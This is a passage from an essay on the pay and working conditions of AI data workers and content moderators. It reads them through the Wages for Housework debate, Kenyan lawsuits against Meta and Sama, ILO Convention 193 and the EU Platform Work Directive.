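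But housewifization explains the pay of data workers less well than that of lace makers. Many data workers are men, and few people suppose that a man with a computer has a wife supporting him. By 2007 Mies was applying the term to men too, because more and more of them had insecure, low-paid work without legal protection. She noted that others now called this precarious work. This wider meaning describes data workers' conditions very well but doesn't explain them.

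Support at home could also lower pay in a simpler way, whatever anyone believes about housewives. Suppose a platform offers $1 an hour. Someone who lives rent-free with her parents can accept this, but someone who lives alone can't. If enough people have relatives to rely on, the platform can fill its tasks without offering more, and the person who lives alone must take the same rate or find other work. This mechanism is plausible, but none of the surveys tests it. Poverty would also explain low rates, since a dollar an hour was good money in a country where the monthly minimum wage was below $20.

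### Two different claims

Paid data workers already earn some kind of wage. They object to how low it is and which hours it leaves out, so their demand is closer to an ordinary union demand than to the housewives' demand. Paying the Kenyan worker for her 20 unpaid hours at her usual rate would cost only Ksh 2,731 a month, or about $21. Raising her pay to the living tariff would cost more, and how much of that the vendor could afford depends on what each company in the chain keeps.

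Data workers' relatives have the same claim that the Wages for Housework campaigners originally made. Wilmar's mother-in-law ran the household without a wage. Her work kept someone fit to label images, but it looked like a private kindness. The platform benefited without having to know she existed.

The withdrawal test gives the same result for her as for a housewife in the 1970s. If she stopped, the platform would pass Wilmar's tasks to another worker. If all such relatives stopped, platforms might have to pay more, but they could also recruit in other countries or use more AI feedback.

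Seccombe's point about the housewife's keep also applies to Wilmar's mother-in-law if she lives partly on his earnings. A more serious objection to making AI companies pay her is that her work isn't specific to AI. She would cook the same meals if Wilmar drove a taxi, so her claim on an AI developer is no stronger than her claim on a taxi company would be.

The campaigners demanded a wage from the state, which would avoid this problem only if employers paid tax where the housework is done. According to Posada, the platforms paid no tax in Venezuela.

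## What a wage demand can win

If a government had agreed to pay Wilmar's mother-in-law for running the household, the campaigners would not have wanted her to go on doing the same work for the money. Federici wrote that asking for pay was the first step towards refusing housework.

Federici reasoned that asking for money turns housework from part of a woman's nature into a job, which people can bargain over or refuse. She therefore thought a housewife's demand went further than a factory worker's pay claim, since a factory worker who wins a rise is still a factory worker. She compared the housewife to a slave who, by struggling for a wage, struggles against slavery.

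Some women feared that a husband would expect even more housework from a wife who was paid for it. Federici answered that husbands expected so much because they thought housework took women little effort, and that they would change only when they saw it as work that women were determined to refuse. No government has properly tested which view is right. The women Kotiswaran studied in India did no less unpaid work after receiving cash transfers, but the transfers are too small to show what a full wage would do.

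### A demand nobody expects to win

Ellen Malos, who edited a collection on the housework debate, wrote in 1980 that it was "still not clear" whether the campaigners really wanted the wages they were demanding. The political theorist Kathi Weeks, in *The Problem with Work*, thinks they wanted the money, but also the effect that demanding it would have on the women who took part.

Weeks sees two such effects. Anyone who hears "wages for housework" has to work out why somebody might owe a housewife a wage, and so begins to connect the kitchen with the factory. She calls this the demand as a perspective. She also calls the demand a provocation, because the campaigners didn't try to sound reasonable or to compromise. Their notice to all governments called for immediate, backdated payment in cash, which Weeks compares to a ransom demand. She thinks this style suited women who were expected to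 be modest and self-sacrificing, because it gave them practice in wanting more and in acting together.

*Feminist Demands and the Problem of Housework* (Forrester, 2022) explains that, in what Selma James called "the perspective of winning", making the demand was already a display of power, even if no government paid. Forrester thinks that a demand can show people their situation, bring a group together and describe the world the group wants. She argues that the campaign managed the first two but failed at the third, because a listener could not tell from the words "wages for housework" that the speaker wanted to abolish housework. Many people heard only a request to pay housewives. This misunderstanding helped the campaign find allies among people who wanted higher family allowances and welfare payments, but also led other feminists to dismiss the demand as a way of keeping women at home.

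Weeks shares part of that criticism. She thinks paying housewives would strengthen the division of labour between men and women and extend the wage system, which she would rather weaken. She now prefers a basic income. Kintominas quotes her remark that hardly any feminist political vision "has less credibility today" than wages for housework.

Seeing the demand as a provocation has its own weakness. If a demand can succeed when everybody refuses it, it is hard to say what would count as failure. One fair measure is whether it brought people together, and by that measure the campaign had a little success. It won a vote in Brussels and another in Houston, but it stayed small.

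### Davis's objection

The objection that matters most for data workers comes from Angela Davis, who concluded in *Women, Race and Class* (1981) that a wage for housework does not bring respect with it. Her chapter "The Approaching Obsolescence of Housework" pointed out that Black women in the United States had been paid for housework for decades. By 1930 three in five Black women with jobs were domestic servants, and in 1960 a third still were. Many had to neglect their own homes and children to look after a white family's. In 1976 a full-time household worker earned an average of $2,732, or about $1.37 an hour over a year of 2,000 hours. Minimum wage law had covered these workers for several years, but 40 per cent of them still earned far less than they should have.

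Davis also doubted that money would fix what housewives disliked about their lives. Women told the sociologist Ann Oakley that housework was boring and never finished. The researcher Myra Ferree interviewed more than a hundred women near Boston and found that housewives unhappy with their lives outnumbered unhappy wives with jobs by nearly two to one, although most of the jobs were dull ones in shops, offices and factories. The employed wives valued getting out and seeing other people. Davis wanted women to look for jobs, where they could join unions and confront an employer together. She thought a government pay cheque would only make "domestic slavery" more legitimate.

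Her argument was weaker when she wrote that women on welfare had rarely asked for payment for keeping house and preferred a guaranteed income. The National Welfare Rights Organization did support a guaranteed income, but two of the movement's leaders joined Prescod and Brown in Houston to have welfare called a wage. The newsletter Prescod and Brown handed out there, which Callaci quotes, put both ideas in one sentence: "We need more money to work less."

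In a 1977 article that Davis quotes, Pat Sweeney, one of the campaign's American representatives, answered the charge that it would tie women to the home. Like Dalla Costa, Sweeney thought nobody has a reason to shorten unpaid work. Employers bring in machines to save labour only after workers have made it expensive, so women had to make housework cost something before anyone would reduce it. Davis asked whether this was a strategy or "an unrealisable dream". She also asked where striking housewives would go if they left home, and how they would find each other.

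Federici had already replied to people who saw jobs as a way out of housework. She wrote that many women had taken factory jobs long before and found that "the overalls did not give us more power than the apron". They now had to do both jobs and had less time to fight.

But the best reply to Davis is in her own chapter. She says that household workers' pay is closer to a wife's allowance than to a worker's wage because they "stand in the shadow of the housewife". If that is right, maids earned little partly because wives did the same work for nothing, and paying wives might have raised what maids could ask for. Davis concluded instead that household workers should distance themselves from the housewife. She noted with approval that one of their unions called itself the Household Technicians of America, and that its members wanted a clear list of their duties, since a housewife's duties have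 no limit.

Davis opposed paying a woman to stay isolated at home, but she did not object to paying people for housework as such. She imagined teams of trained, well-paid workers going from home to home with advanced cleaning machines, at public expense.

Data workers are closer to Davis's maids than to Federici's housewives because they already earn money for their work. Most get little pay or respect. If Davis was right, higher pay alone would not bring them more respect.

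### What data workers ask for

Data workers have drawn up demands of their own. At a meeting in Nairobi, content moderators and works council members (elected employee representatives) from Germany met founders of the African Content Moderators Union and members of the Data Labelers Association. SUPERRR Lab's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions* lists the eight demands they agreed on. SUPERRR Lab, a German non-profit, arranged the meeting with the Kenyan group Siasa Place and Germany's development agency, so the list may partly reflect German ideas of a good job.

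| What workers might want | What the joint demands contain |
|---|---|
| Better pay | Extra pay for nights, weekends and overtime; refunds for equipment and internet; the same standards for benefits and conditions in every country |
| Steadier contracts | Long contracts as employees, signed directly with the technology company |
| Care for mental health | Independent clinicians at any hour; checks on how much each worker can tolerate; support after leaving |
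| Recognition | Status as an occupation, with training and certificates |
| Freedom to speak | An end to secrecy agreements; no interference with unions or works councils |
| More work | Nothing |
| An end to the work | Nothing |

These demands are very close to those of Davis's household workers. The data workers ask companies to remove the phrase "any other duties" from their contracts, and they want a certificate from an accredited institution, much as the maids wanted to be technicians.

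The moderators did not demand more work, though Yang's interviewees complained of too little and two-thirds of the American raters in the AWU-CWA survey spent hours each week waiting for tasks. A long contract as an employee would solve much the same problem, since the employer would have to pay for the quiet days. The moderators also come mostly from offices, where work is steadier than on an open platform. Platform workers who log on at four in the morning might have put the supply of tasks first.

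Nobody at the meeting asked to abolish the work, even though the moderators describe depression, insomnia and post-traumatic stress as risks of the job. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, told the AI Now Institute, an American research group, that she resents that data work is called an entry-level or temporary job after people have done it for ten years. She wants normal hours, holidays, money for hospital bills and for companies to stop closing workers' accounts without good reason. These are requests for a permanent job, and Federici would have called them a struggle within the worker's role.

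Kinyua comes closer to refusal in wanting to meet the clients, learn what technology she is helping to build and ask whether it is meant to help people. A colleague of hers works for Tech for Animals, an organisation that explains what its AI is for and includes him in decisions. Someone who knows a project's purpose can decline to work on it, but most raters now have no way of doing so, even if they could afford to.

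Sweeney's argument about machines also works against data workers. A housewife whose demands led somebody to invent a better dishwasher would have gained free time and lost nothing. A rater whose demands raise the price of ratings gives the developer another reason to use AI judges, which already cost far less, and she loses her income when they take over the task. She would need some other claim on the developer or the state before she could welcome the machine as Sweeney did.

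On Forrester's terms, the joint demands are clearer than the campaign's slogan. They describe both the first step and the final aim, a secure job with a company that acknowledges employing the worker. They also cover moderators, annotators and workers on online platforms, bringing together people who might not have thought of themselves as one group. Whether the demands can win anything depends on what happens if the companies refuse them.

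### Reykjavík and Nairobi

In *Permanent Reproductive Crisis*, an interview by Marina Vishmidt, Federici gave Iceland as an example when asked whether unpaid women had any power. On 24 October 1975, women there stopped work both in their jobs and at home. The Redstockings, a radical feminist group, had been proposing a strike since 1970. Some of the other women's organisations disliked the word, and strikes outside the trade unions were illegal, so the groups agreed to call it a "day off".

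*50 years ago, the women of Iceland took a day off* (Rifkin, 2025) describes how the strike closed schools, nurseries, theatres, big shops and fish factories. Fathers took their children to the office, and shops sold out of sausages, which are easy to cook. Typesetters at one newspaper came in after midnight to finish the edition so that the strike would be on the front page.

The usual claim is that 90 per cent of Iceland's women took part. Rifkin repeats it, as does *When Icelandic women brought the country to a stand-still*, an article by UNRIC, the United Nations information centre in Brussels. A Finnish newspaper printed the same figure at the time, but the number may come partly from the organisers, who had told the press to expect 80 to 100 per cent. In *The 1975 Icelandic 'Women's day off' in Nordic print media*, Kurvinen and Pálmadóttir (2024) say more cautiously that a majority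 took part in the action or supported it, though they also describe the stoppage as nearly total. Rifkin puts the Reykjavík rally at 25,000 people and UNRIC at 30,000, while a Danish journalist who was there wrote of up to 40,000. Iceland had about 220,000 people, so even the lowest figure would mean that more than a fifth of the country's women and girls attended.

Iceland passed an equal rights law a year after the 1975 women's strike, and in 1980 its voters elected Vigdís Finnbogadóttir president. Many Icelanders trace these changes to the strike, but nobody can tell how much would have happened without it. The strike did not win a wage for housework, which its organisers had not asked for. Pálmadóttir told Rifkin that one-day strikes achieve little unless people go on organising afterwards, and that women in Iceland still do most of the housework.

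In February 2026 workers at Sama in Nairobi told Swedish newspapers that they had to watch intimate footage from the cameras in Meta's smart glasses. Less than two months later, Meta ended its contract with Sama, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Sama tried to change Meta's mind and failed, and on 16 April it announced redundancies for 1,108 employees (Kimani, 2026, *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*). The timing makes it reasonable to suspect a connection between the newspaper reports and Meta's decision, but does not prove one. allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends* concludes that Kenyan outsourcing depends on a handful of foreign clients.

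The Icelandic women had two advantages over Sama's workers. They were half the country's adults, so nobody could replace them the same day, and they lived in the same towns as the people they cooked for and worked with, so everybody noticed their absence at once. The people who wear the glasses would not notice if a thousand annotators in Nairobi stayed at home.

An invented example shows how the cost of replacing workers limits what they can win. A developer uses 1,000 annotators at one vendor, each earning $200 a month. Moving the work to another vendor would cost the developer $300,000 in delays, training and early mistakes, and the second vendor charges the old rate. If the annotators ask for a rise, the developer will pay it only while the total stays below $300,000. That comes to $300 for each worker over the life of the project:

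greatest total gain per worker = cost of moving the work / number of workers

With a year left on the project, the annotators could win a raise of at most $25 a month, or 12.5 per cent, because their departure would cost the developer $300,000. Twenty physicists whose departure would cost the same amount could win up to $15,000 each. The annotators' limit would rise if the second vendor's workers asked for the same increase, because the developer would then save nothing by moving the work to them. The developer would then pay up to the cost of the next alternative, such as AI judges.

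This is a good reason for data workers to organise across borders, and some have begun to. Kinyua says the Data Labelers Association started after a visit from a German works council. It now belongs to the African Tech Workers Movement, which also includes moderators, drivers and delivery workers, and to a wider alliance with members in the Philippines and the United States. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta* reports that more than 150 moderators who worked on Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI products formed a union in May 2023, the first of its kind in Africa.

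So far workers have won organisations and publicity, but much less in pay or contracts. Kinyua believes that naming companies works because they fear for their reputations, but she gives no example of a rise that workers gained this way. She gave the interview before Meta left Sama, where workers had done much as she advised. Organisers also risk losing work. After an earlier contract between Meta and Sama ended, lawyers for former moderators alleged that the moderators had lost their jobs for organising and speaking out, and that Meta had told the next vendor, Majorel, not to hire anyone from Sama. Meta and Sama called the job losses redundancies.

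The history of domestic workers gives some grounds for patience. Federici told Vishmidt that New York had adopted part of a domestic workers' bill of rights in 2010, after the workers had campaigned for years, though California's governor had rejected a similar bill. The workers' movement also helped bring about Convention 189, the International Labour Organization treaty that gives domestic workers the same basic rights as other workers. But families still needed cleaners and nannies throughout those years, and the demand for raters may not last as long.

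### When other people depend on the work

Safety reviewers face a further difficulty if they strike, because other people may get hurt. Federici saw this in 1975, when she listed "the fact that other people's lives depend on us" among the things nurses, maids and teachers had in common with housewives. This made it harder for them to fight for better conditions.

Federici returned to the problem in *Silvia Federici on refusal, care work and choice* (Gago and Federici, 2023), after more than 7,000 nurses went on strike at two New York hospitals in January 2023. She calls the warning that a strike will harm patients blackmail, and says that women face the same blackmail at home. The nurses went on strike despite the warning and won. She argues that hospitals had already put patients at risk by lengthening hours and cutting pay until the staff were exhausted.

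Safety reviewers can make a similar argument. If a company gives them ten seconds to decide whether a message is a suicide threat, and no rest after a day of reading such messages, they will miss some of the threats. A week-long strike that wins them more time could protect more people over a year than it endangers. This depends on how well reviewers perform when tired, which researchers know little about.

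The danger to others makes reviewers' low pay harder to defend, since a company that tells the public how seriously it takes safety can't easily tell its reviewers that their work is trivial. The joint demands call data work "critical safety work" and ask for employee status on that ground. But the importance of a job doesn't set its wage, as the history of paid housework shows. Relying on this argument is also risky. Federici cites the historian Premilla Nadasen, who objects to the phrase "care work" for domestic labour because it implies that women deserve rights for their devotion and not simply because they are workers. Tying rights to safety would similarly imply that a rater who compares recipes deserves less sick pay than a reviewer who reads threats.

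The nature of safety reviewers' work mostly weakens their power to strike. If they stop reviewing flagged conversations for a week, a teenager who has written about killing herself may get no help. She and her family suffer, while the developer might lose nothing that week. A strike puts pressure on the employer only if the harm leads to lawsuits, regulatory action or bad press. The reviewers know what is in the queue, so they feel pressure immediately. Hospital patients know about their nurses and may support them in a strike, but most chatbot users have never heard of safety reviewers.

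Reviewers can still strike with less risk to others than a mother can, because a developer given a week's notice can make its chatbot refuse more requests, or suspend a risky feature, until they return. If the developer keeps the service running without review, it bears most of the blame for any resulting harm, though the strikers share some if they knew in advance that it would do this. A regulator could strengthen the reviewers' position by forbidding companies to run certain services without human review. A strike would then cost the developer its revenue from those services and endanger far fewer people.

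Reviewers could also refuse only part of the work. Federici told Vishmidt that people can't refuse all reproductive work without destroying themselves and those they care for, but can refuse the part that serves employers. In a moderation office, workers might keep checking child abuse and threats to life but stop removing spam and labelling examples for the next model. However, the company could withstand this kind of strike for much longer than a full one. Reviewers would also have to know which tasks protect people and which only improve the product, and vendors do not always tell them.

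A strike by red-teamers would be the easiest to justify morally, provided it came before a release, when a delay would harm only the developer. If the developer went ahead without finishing the tests, the red-teamers could put pressure on it by telling the public, but a secrecy agreement would usually forbid that.

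## Contractors in other countries

The women who demanded wages for housework in Padua, London or Brooklyn directed that demand at a state that already governed and taxed them. Most could vote, and they could protest outside the ministry.

A contractor in Nairobi who rates answers for a Californian developer cannot vote in the United States and often has no contract with the developer. Kenya can tax her earnings, but the developer books most of its profits elsewhere. Whether anyone could make the developer pay her more depends on how the money reaches her and what each party along the way owes her.

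### From the developer's price to the worker's pay

A developer usually buys ratings from a vendor. The vendor may have its own staff do the rating, post the tasks on its own platform (as Scale AI does with Outlier), or pass them to another company that recruits people locally.

| Who pays | For what | What it owes the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Ratings that follow its instructions | Usually nothing by contract |
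| Vendor with employees | Hours worked in its office | Wages, notice and redundancy pay under local law |
| Platform with contractors | Tasks it accepts | The agreed price, on terms the platform wrote |
| Money changer | Nothing, since it takes a fee | Local currency in exchange for dollars |

Vendors pass the developer's instructions to workers almost unchanged, as Miceli and Posada found in Venezuela and Argentina, but the developer usually has legal duties only to the vendor.

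Companies rarely publish the prices in these contracts. The best-known exception is from late 2021, when OpenAI hired Sama to label descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse to train a filter to recognise them. In January 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, while the workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2, or 11 to 16 per cent of that price.

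Sama told TIME that the rate also paid for its offices, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders, and that workers could earn as much as $3.74 an hour after tax. Even then, workers would have received only 30 per cent of the rate.

Pay was such a small part of the price that a large rise need not have cost OpenAI much. Doubling a worker's pay from $2 to $4 an hour would have raised the price by 16 per cent, to $14.50, if Sama had passed on only the extra wages. TIME put the value of the contracts at about $200,000, which would buy 16,000 hours at the agreed rate, so the rise would have cost about $32,000. If Sama had instead kept the same ratio of price to pay, the price would have doubled to $25.

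The size of the vendor's profit matters too. If Sama's profit was, say, $1 an hour, it could not have paid for a $2 rise on its own, and the client that could afford the rise had no contract with the worker.

This is one contract, now five years old, and there seems to be no recent one for which both the developer's price and the worker's pay are public. Vendors' margins in 2026 could be higher or lower. Competition ought to push them down, although a developer that needs a secret project done quickly may not shop around. Meta owns 49 per cent of Scale AI, so part of whatever Scale keeps belongs to one of its reported customers.

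### Suing the company at the top

A worker who can't get more out of the vendor may try to hold its client responsible in court, as former moderators in Kenya have done. Sama did most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa from Nairobi, as Hellerstein reports in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (2023). Daniel Motaung, a moderator whom Sama had dismissed, sued Sama and Meta in Kenya in 2022, and a larger group of moderators sued in 2023. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024 and allowed the cases against Meta to go ahead, without deciding whether Meta had done anything wrong.

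Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* describes another suit, in which an employee code-named MAE accuses Meta and Sama's Kenyan company of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who did not obey. The 30 moderators are claiming Ksh 120 million each, or roughly $920,000. An average man in the Kenyan pay survey would need more than 380 years to earn that, so the claim must be mostly for damage to the moderators' health, not back pay. According to Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, more than 100 former workers are seeking redress for conditions they call exploitative. Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026) shows that responsibility for harm to the moderators' mental health was still in dispute in November 2026.

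By then Sama, one of the defendants, had written to its creditors that it was winding down and liquidating its assets, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. People with undecided claims against a company in liquidation often have to wait behind other creditors and may get very little. Meta can pay, but the moderators would first have to show that it owed them money even though Sama had hired them.

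Sama blames its collapse on the lawsuits, and supporters of outsourcing can fairly cite it as a warning. But Sama had also lost its contract with Meta in April, and after losing such a large client it might well have failed without any lawsuits.

The moderators can't count on their own government either. On 12 November 2026 another case against Meta returned to Kenya's High Court. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan legal group, the Katiba Institute, allege that Meta's algorithms spread hatred during the war in Tigray. The case concerns victims of the posts rather than moderators, but it also requires a Kenyan court to judge an American company. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) argues that Kenya's government has in effect sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. The Italian and British states ignored the demand for housework wages, but they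 didn't need to worry that the housework would move abroad.

American contractors have an easier legal route. Since December 2024 some have sued Scale AI and Surge AI, another vendor, in California, arguing that the companies wrongly treated them as self-employed. California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business, which is hard to show for raters when the company sells ratings. In May 2025 the US Department of Labor dropped a separate investigation of Scale. A victory in the Californian suits would help people who did the work in California, but the state's labour law would not cover a rater in Nairobi doing the same tasks on the same platform.

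### Convention 193

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions write labour treaties together, adopted Convention 193, the first treaty devoted to platform work, on 12 June 2026. Valerio De Stefano, a labour lawyer, goes through it article by article in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026). He drafted a version of the treaty for the international trade union confederation and assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, so his readings tend to favour workers where the wording is loose.

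Article 1 defines a digital platform worker as someone who works through a platform "for remuneration or payment", regardless of legal employment status. This covers self-employed annotators as well as employees, and online work as well as deliveries. Unpaid users have no rights under the Convention, however often they click thumbs-down. Wilmar's mother-in-law also has none, because she cooks for a data worker but is not a data worker herself.

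The treaty also places its main duties on parties other than the developer, at least in the usual chain. Besides the worker, Article 1 describes a platform that organises the work, an intermediary that may supply the worker to the platform, and a "recipient or requestor" that asks for the service. A developer that buys ratings is the requestor, and the main duties fall on the other two. It would count as a platform only if it organised the work itself, as Microsoft does on its own platform. A vendor whose managers give out tasks in an office may not count as a platform either, though its staff usually have employment contracts and can rely on ordinary labour law.

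Article 10 requires that workers get what they are owed on time and in full. Employees must also earn at least the minimum wage, if their country has one, and tips don't count towards it. For other workers, governments only have to "give consideration" to whether the same measures should apply. De Stefano calls this a clear step forward because it makes the pay of self-employed people a matter for wage policy. But a government could consider the measures, reject them and still meet its obligation. Article 10 also doesn't specify whether the minimum has to cover the time workers spend waiting for tasks.

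Article 9 may therefore help a contractor more than Article 10. It requires governments to decide who is an employee mainly by the facts of the work, such as who sets the price and who monitors the worker. De Stefano thinks it leaves room for national laws that presume employment. A rater whose platform sets her pay, takes screenshots and can close her account has a good case for employee status under such a test. If she won, her government would have to ensure she got a minimum wage, instead of only having to consider one.

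Several other articles bear on complaints that data workers already have:

| Article | Rule | A data worker it could help |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Workers may leave a situation they reasonably believe is an imminent and serious danger to life or health | A moderator who can't bear another violent video |
| 11 | Platforms must explain pay and deductions clearly | A rater who can't tell why a task paid less than advertised |
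| 15 | Workers can ask for written reasons when an automated decision harms them, and for a review if it costs them pay or their account | A contractor whose account closes after an automatic alert |
| 16 | Platforms may use workers' data only in ways compatible with their rights | An organiser whose messages could identify her |

De Stefano thinks Article 5 should protect online workers from harmful content. But it offers less protection than it may seem to, because the harm moderators describe builds up over months, and an employer could argue that no single video is an imminent danger to anyone's life or health.

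### Which country's law?

Under Article 19, the law governing a worker's terms should "preferably" be that of the country where she works, unless national law or an international agreement provides otherwise, and "taking into account the contractual arrangements". A platform's lawyers will probably point to the last phrase, since the platform wrote the contract and can name any law it likes. De Stefano argues that such a clause is only one factor for a court to weigh, and that a clause sending workers to a distant court would take away the easy access to remedies that Article 21 gives them.

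His reading is the fairer one, but courts will have little evidence to confirm it. The spokespersons for employers and workers negotiated Article 19 and the part of Article 10 on self-employed workers in private, so the public record contains less about the intended meaning of these provisions than for other articles.

Where to sue matters because each worker's claim is small. The Kenyan worker in the earlier example lost about $21 a month through unpaid hours, or roughly $250 a year. She could not sensibly bring that claim in San Francisco, even if she were sure to win.

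The law of the place of work does not always protect a worker best. A rater in Nairobi would gain from Kenyan law if her contract otherwise left her with almost no rights, but she might prefer California's law if it treated her as an employee and Kenya's did not. De Stefano argues that the word "preferably" lets a court choose the more protective law of another country with close enough ties to the work.

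Article 24 requires any country that allows intermediaries to decide which duties fall on them and which on the platform, so that neither can claim the other was supposed to pay. It doesn't prescribe the division. A government could make both liable for the whole of an unpaid wage, or leave nearly all the responsibility with the smaller intermediary, which would do little for workers if that company failed, as Sama has.

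The same article requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. De Stefano insists that platforms can't use this to withhold what workers need to know about their conditions, and notes that Mexico's government made this point in the negotiations. Platforms will presumably argue that the developer's name is a trade secret. A worker would find it hard to argue that the name is part of her working conditions, though she may want it for other reasons, such as deciding whether to object to the project.

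### Where the Convention stands

The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. Employers and unions voted as well as governments, and the governments that withheld support are important for data work. The United States and New Zealand voted against, and Britain and India abstained, according to *National Law Review*. The law firm Littler thinks ratification is unlikely in the United States and more likely in many European countries. American companies could still be affected wherever they engage workers in a country that has ratified it and written it into domestic law.

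The Convention enters into force 12 months after the ILO has registered two ratifications, and for each later country 12 months after its own ratification is registered, according to another law firm, Garrigues. No country seems to have ratified it by early December 2026. Unions in Mauritius met their labour minister on 7 September to press for ratification, according to *Mauritius*, a report by the union federation BWI. If two countries ratified before the end of the year, the Convention would take effect at the end of 2027 and bind only those two. Kenya's ratification would matter far more to the Nairobi rater than California's view of the treaty, because Article 24 applies the Convention to workers and platforms in the territory of each country that joins.

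The ILO can't force anyone to comply, but Le Poidevin explains in a Reuters report that its members can file complaints that lead to investigations and put pressure on governments. A worker could take a platform to court only if her country had ratified the treaty and turned it into national law. Hiriyur (2026) argues in *Why ILO's New Convention On Platform Work Falls Short On Gender Inclusion* that the treaty takes no account of how several disadvantages can combine to affect the same worker. A rule on minimum hourly pay would only partly help someone like the mother in Caracas whom Mushro described, who fits her tasks around her care duties.

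### The European directive

The European Union has gone further on paper, though only for people who work there. Article 5 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, presumes that a person is an employee when the facts show that the platform directs and controls her, and the platform then has to prove otherwise. For contracts that began before 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date, so it gives nobody back pay for earlier years. It also doesn't automatically apply to tax or social security.

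Article 3 requires that people hired through an intermediary have the same protection as those hired directly by the platform, where appropriate by making both companies liable for the same debt. This would help a rater whose local recruiter disappeared with her pay. As in the Convention, however, the rule covers only the platform and the intermediary, not the developer that ordered the ratings.

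Some of the directive's rules protect contractors who never win employee status. Platforms may not use automated monitoring to process data on workers' feelings or private conversations, or to collect data when they aren't working. Only a person may decide to suspend or close an account. Outlier could be an early test of these rules because it takes screenshots and an automatic alert can lead to a suspension. The directive also bans identifying workers by comparing their faces with a stored database. A court would have to decide whether Outlier's face checks do that or only compare a worker with her own photograph.

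The directive covers work "performed in the Union", wherever the platform is based. The five people behind noyb's complaints may benefit from it, if they still work for Outlier. John in Brighton would not, since Britain has left the Union, and neither would anyone in Nairobi. A Kenyan who buys an Austrian's account does the work in Kenya, so the directive doesn't protect her even if the platform's records show an Austrian worker. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that platforms will also have to declare work in the country where people do it. Posada found that platforms paid no tax in Venezuela, which is one reason other governments might want a similar rule.

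Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write all this into national law. Only four met the deadline, as Stawiska reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026), and unions fear that some of the others plan to weaken the protection they already have. The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*.

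EU governments that are late to implement directives risk fines. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch note that the EU's top court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. They also give encouraging examples of workers winning against platforms. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Glovo's couriers were employees, and Spanish authorities now want about €450 million from the company. Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to fire drivers.

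But these cases are all about couriers and drivers, who have to work where their customers are. Deliveroo therefore has to obey Italian law or leave Italy. A developer that finds Italian raters too expensive can use raters in another country and still sell its chatbot to Italians.

### The case for the jobs

Economists who defend outsourced work usually compare it with the workers' other options. A dollar an hour looks shocking in San Francisco, but a worker in Nairobi would compare it with other jobs in Nairobi. Most people in the WageIndicator survey earned at least the minimum for similar jobs, and in Venezuela data work could support a household. Many data workers also complain that they get too few tasks, which supports the economists' argument.

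Economists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a randomised trial in Nairobi with applicants to Sama's training programme. They reported in 2021 that applicants who received both training and a referral to a job at Sama later earned more and had less unemployment than a comparison group. The trial measured the effect of getting a job at Sama, which may have helped people find other work afterwards. It could not show how years of work on the most disturbing material affected people.

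The second part of the defence is that higher pay could send the jobs elsewhere, and the work does move easily. After Sama stopped moderating for Facebook in 2023, Meta's African moderation went to Majorel. By 2025 moderators for Majorel were working in Accra, Ghana, where lawyers were preparing new claims about mental harm. In March 2024 Remotasks, a platform that Scale AI owns, shut out its workers in Kenya at short notice.

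These cases show how little workers in Kenya can rely on foreign clients. They are weaker evidence that high pay drives work away, because no government had just raised a wage floor in any of them. Kenyan workers were cheap when Remotasks left and when Meta ended its contract with Sama in 2026, so low pay evidently didn't save the jobs. Lawsuits, bad press or a developer's changing needs may be better explanations.

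The best-known test of the same fear in another industry had mixed results. In a 2010 paper, Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse studied Indonesian factories during the 1990s, when activists were pressing Nike, Adidas and Reebok to improve pay. They found that wages rose strongly at the factories the activists targeted and that employment there did not fall significantly, although profits dropped and some smaller plants closed. Rating work would be easier to move than shoe production, which needs machines and buildings. AI developers can also replace raters with AI judges, whereas shoe companies in the 1990s had no comparable substitute for their stitchers.

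Some data work, however, is hard to move to another country. Somebody who moderates posts in Amharic or Somali has to know the language, and a developer that wants a contract under German law marked properly needs a German lawyer. A country could raise pay for this kind of work with less risk of losing it. Simple image labelling is much easier to move, because anyone with a laptop can draw boxes round cyclists.

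An invented example shows how the effect of a minimum wage in one country can depend on whether another country adopts it too. Kenya and Ghana each have 1,000 raters earning $2 an hour, and each government is considering a minimum of $3. If both adopt it, developers use a little more AI and each country keeps 900 jobs. If only one does, most of its work moves away, leaving it with 300 jobs while the other country has 1,600. The table gives the raters' combined hourly earnings in each country.

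| | Ghana stays at $2 | Ghana moves to $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya stays at $2 | Kenya $2,000, Ghana $2,000 | Kenya $3,200, Ghana $900 |
| Kenya moves to $3 | Kenya $900, Ghana $3,200 | Kenya $2,700, Ghana $2,700 |

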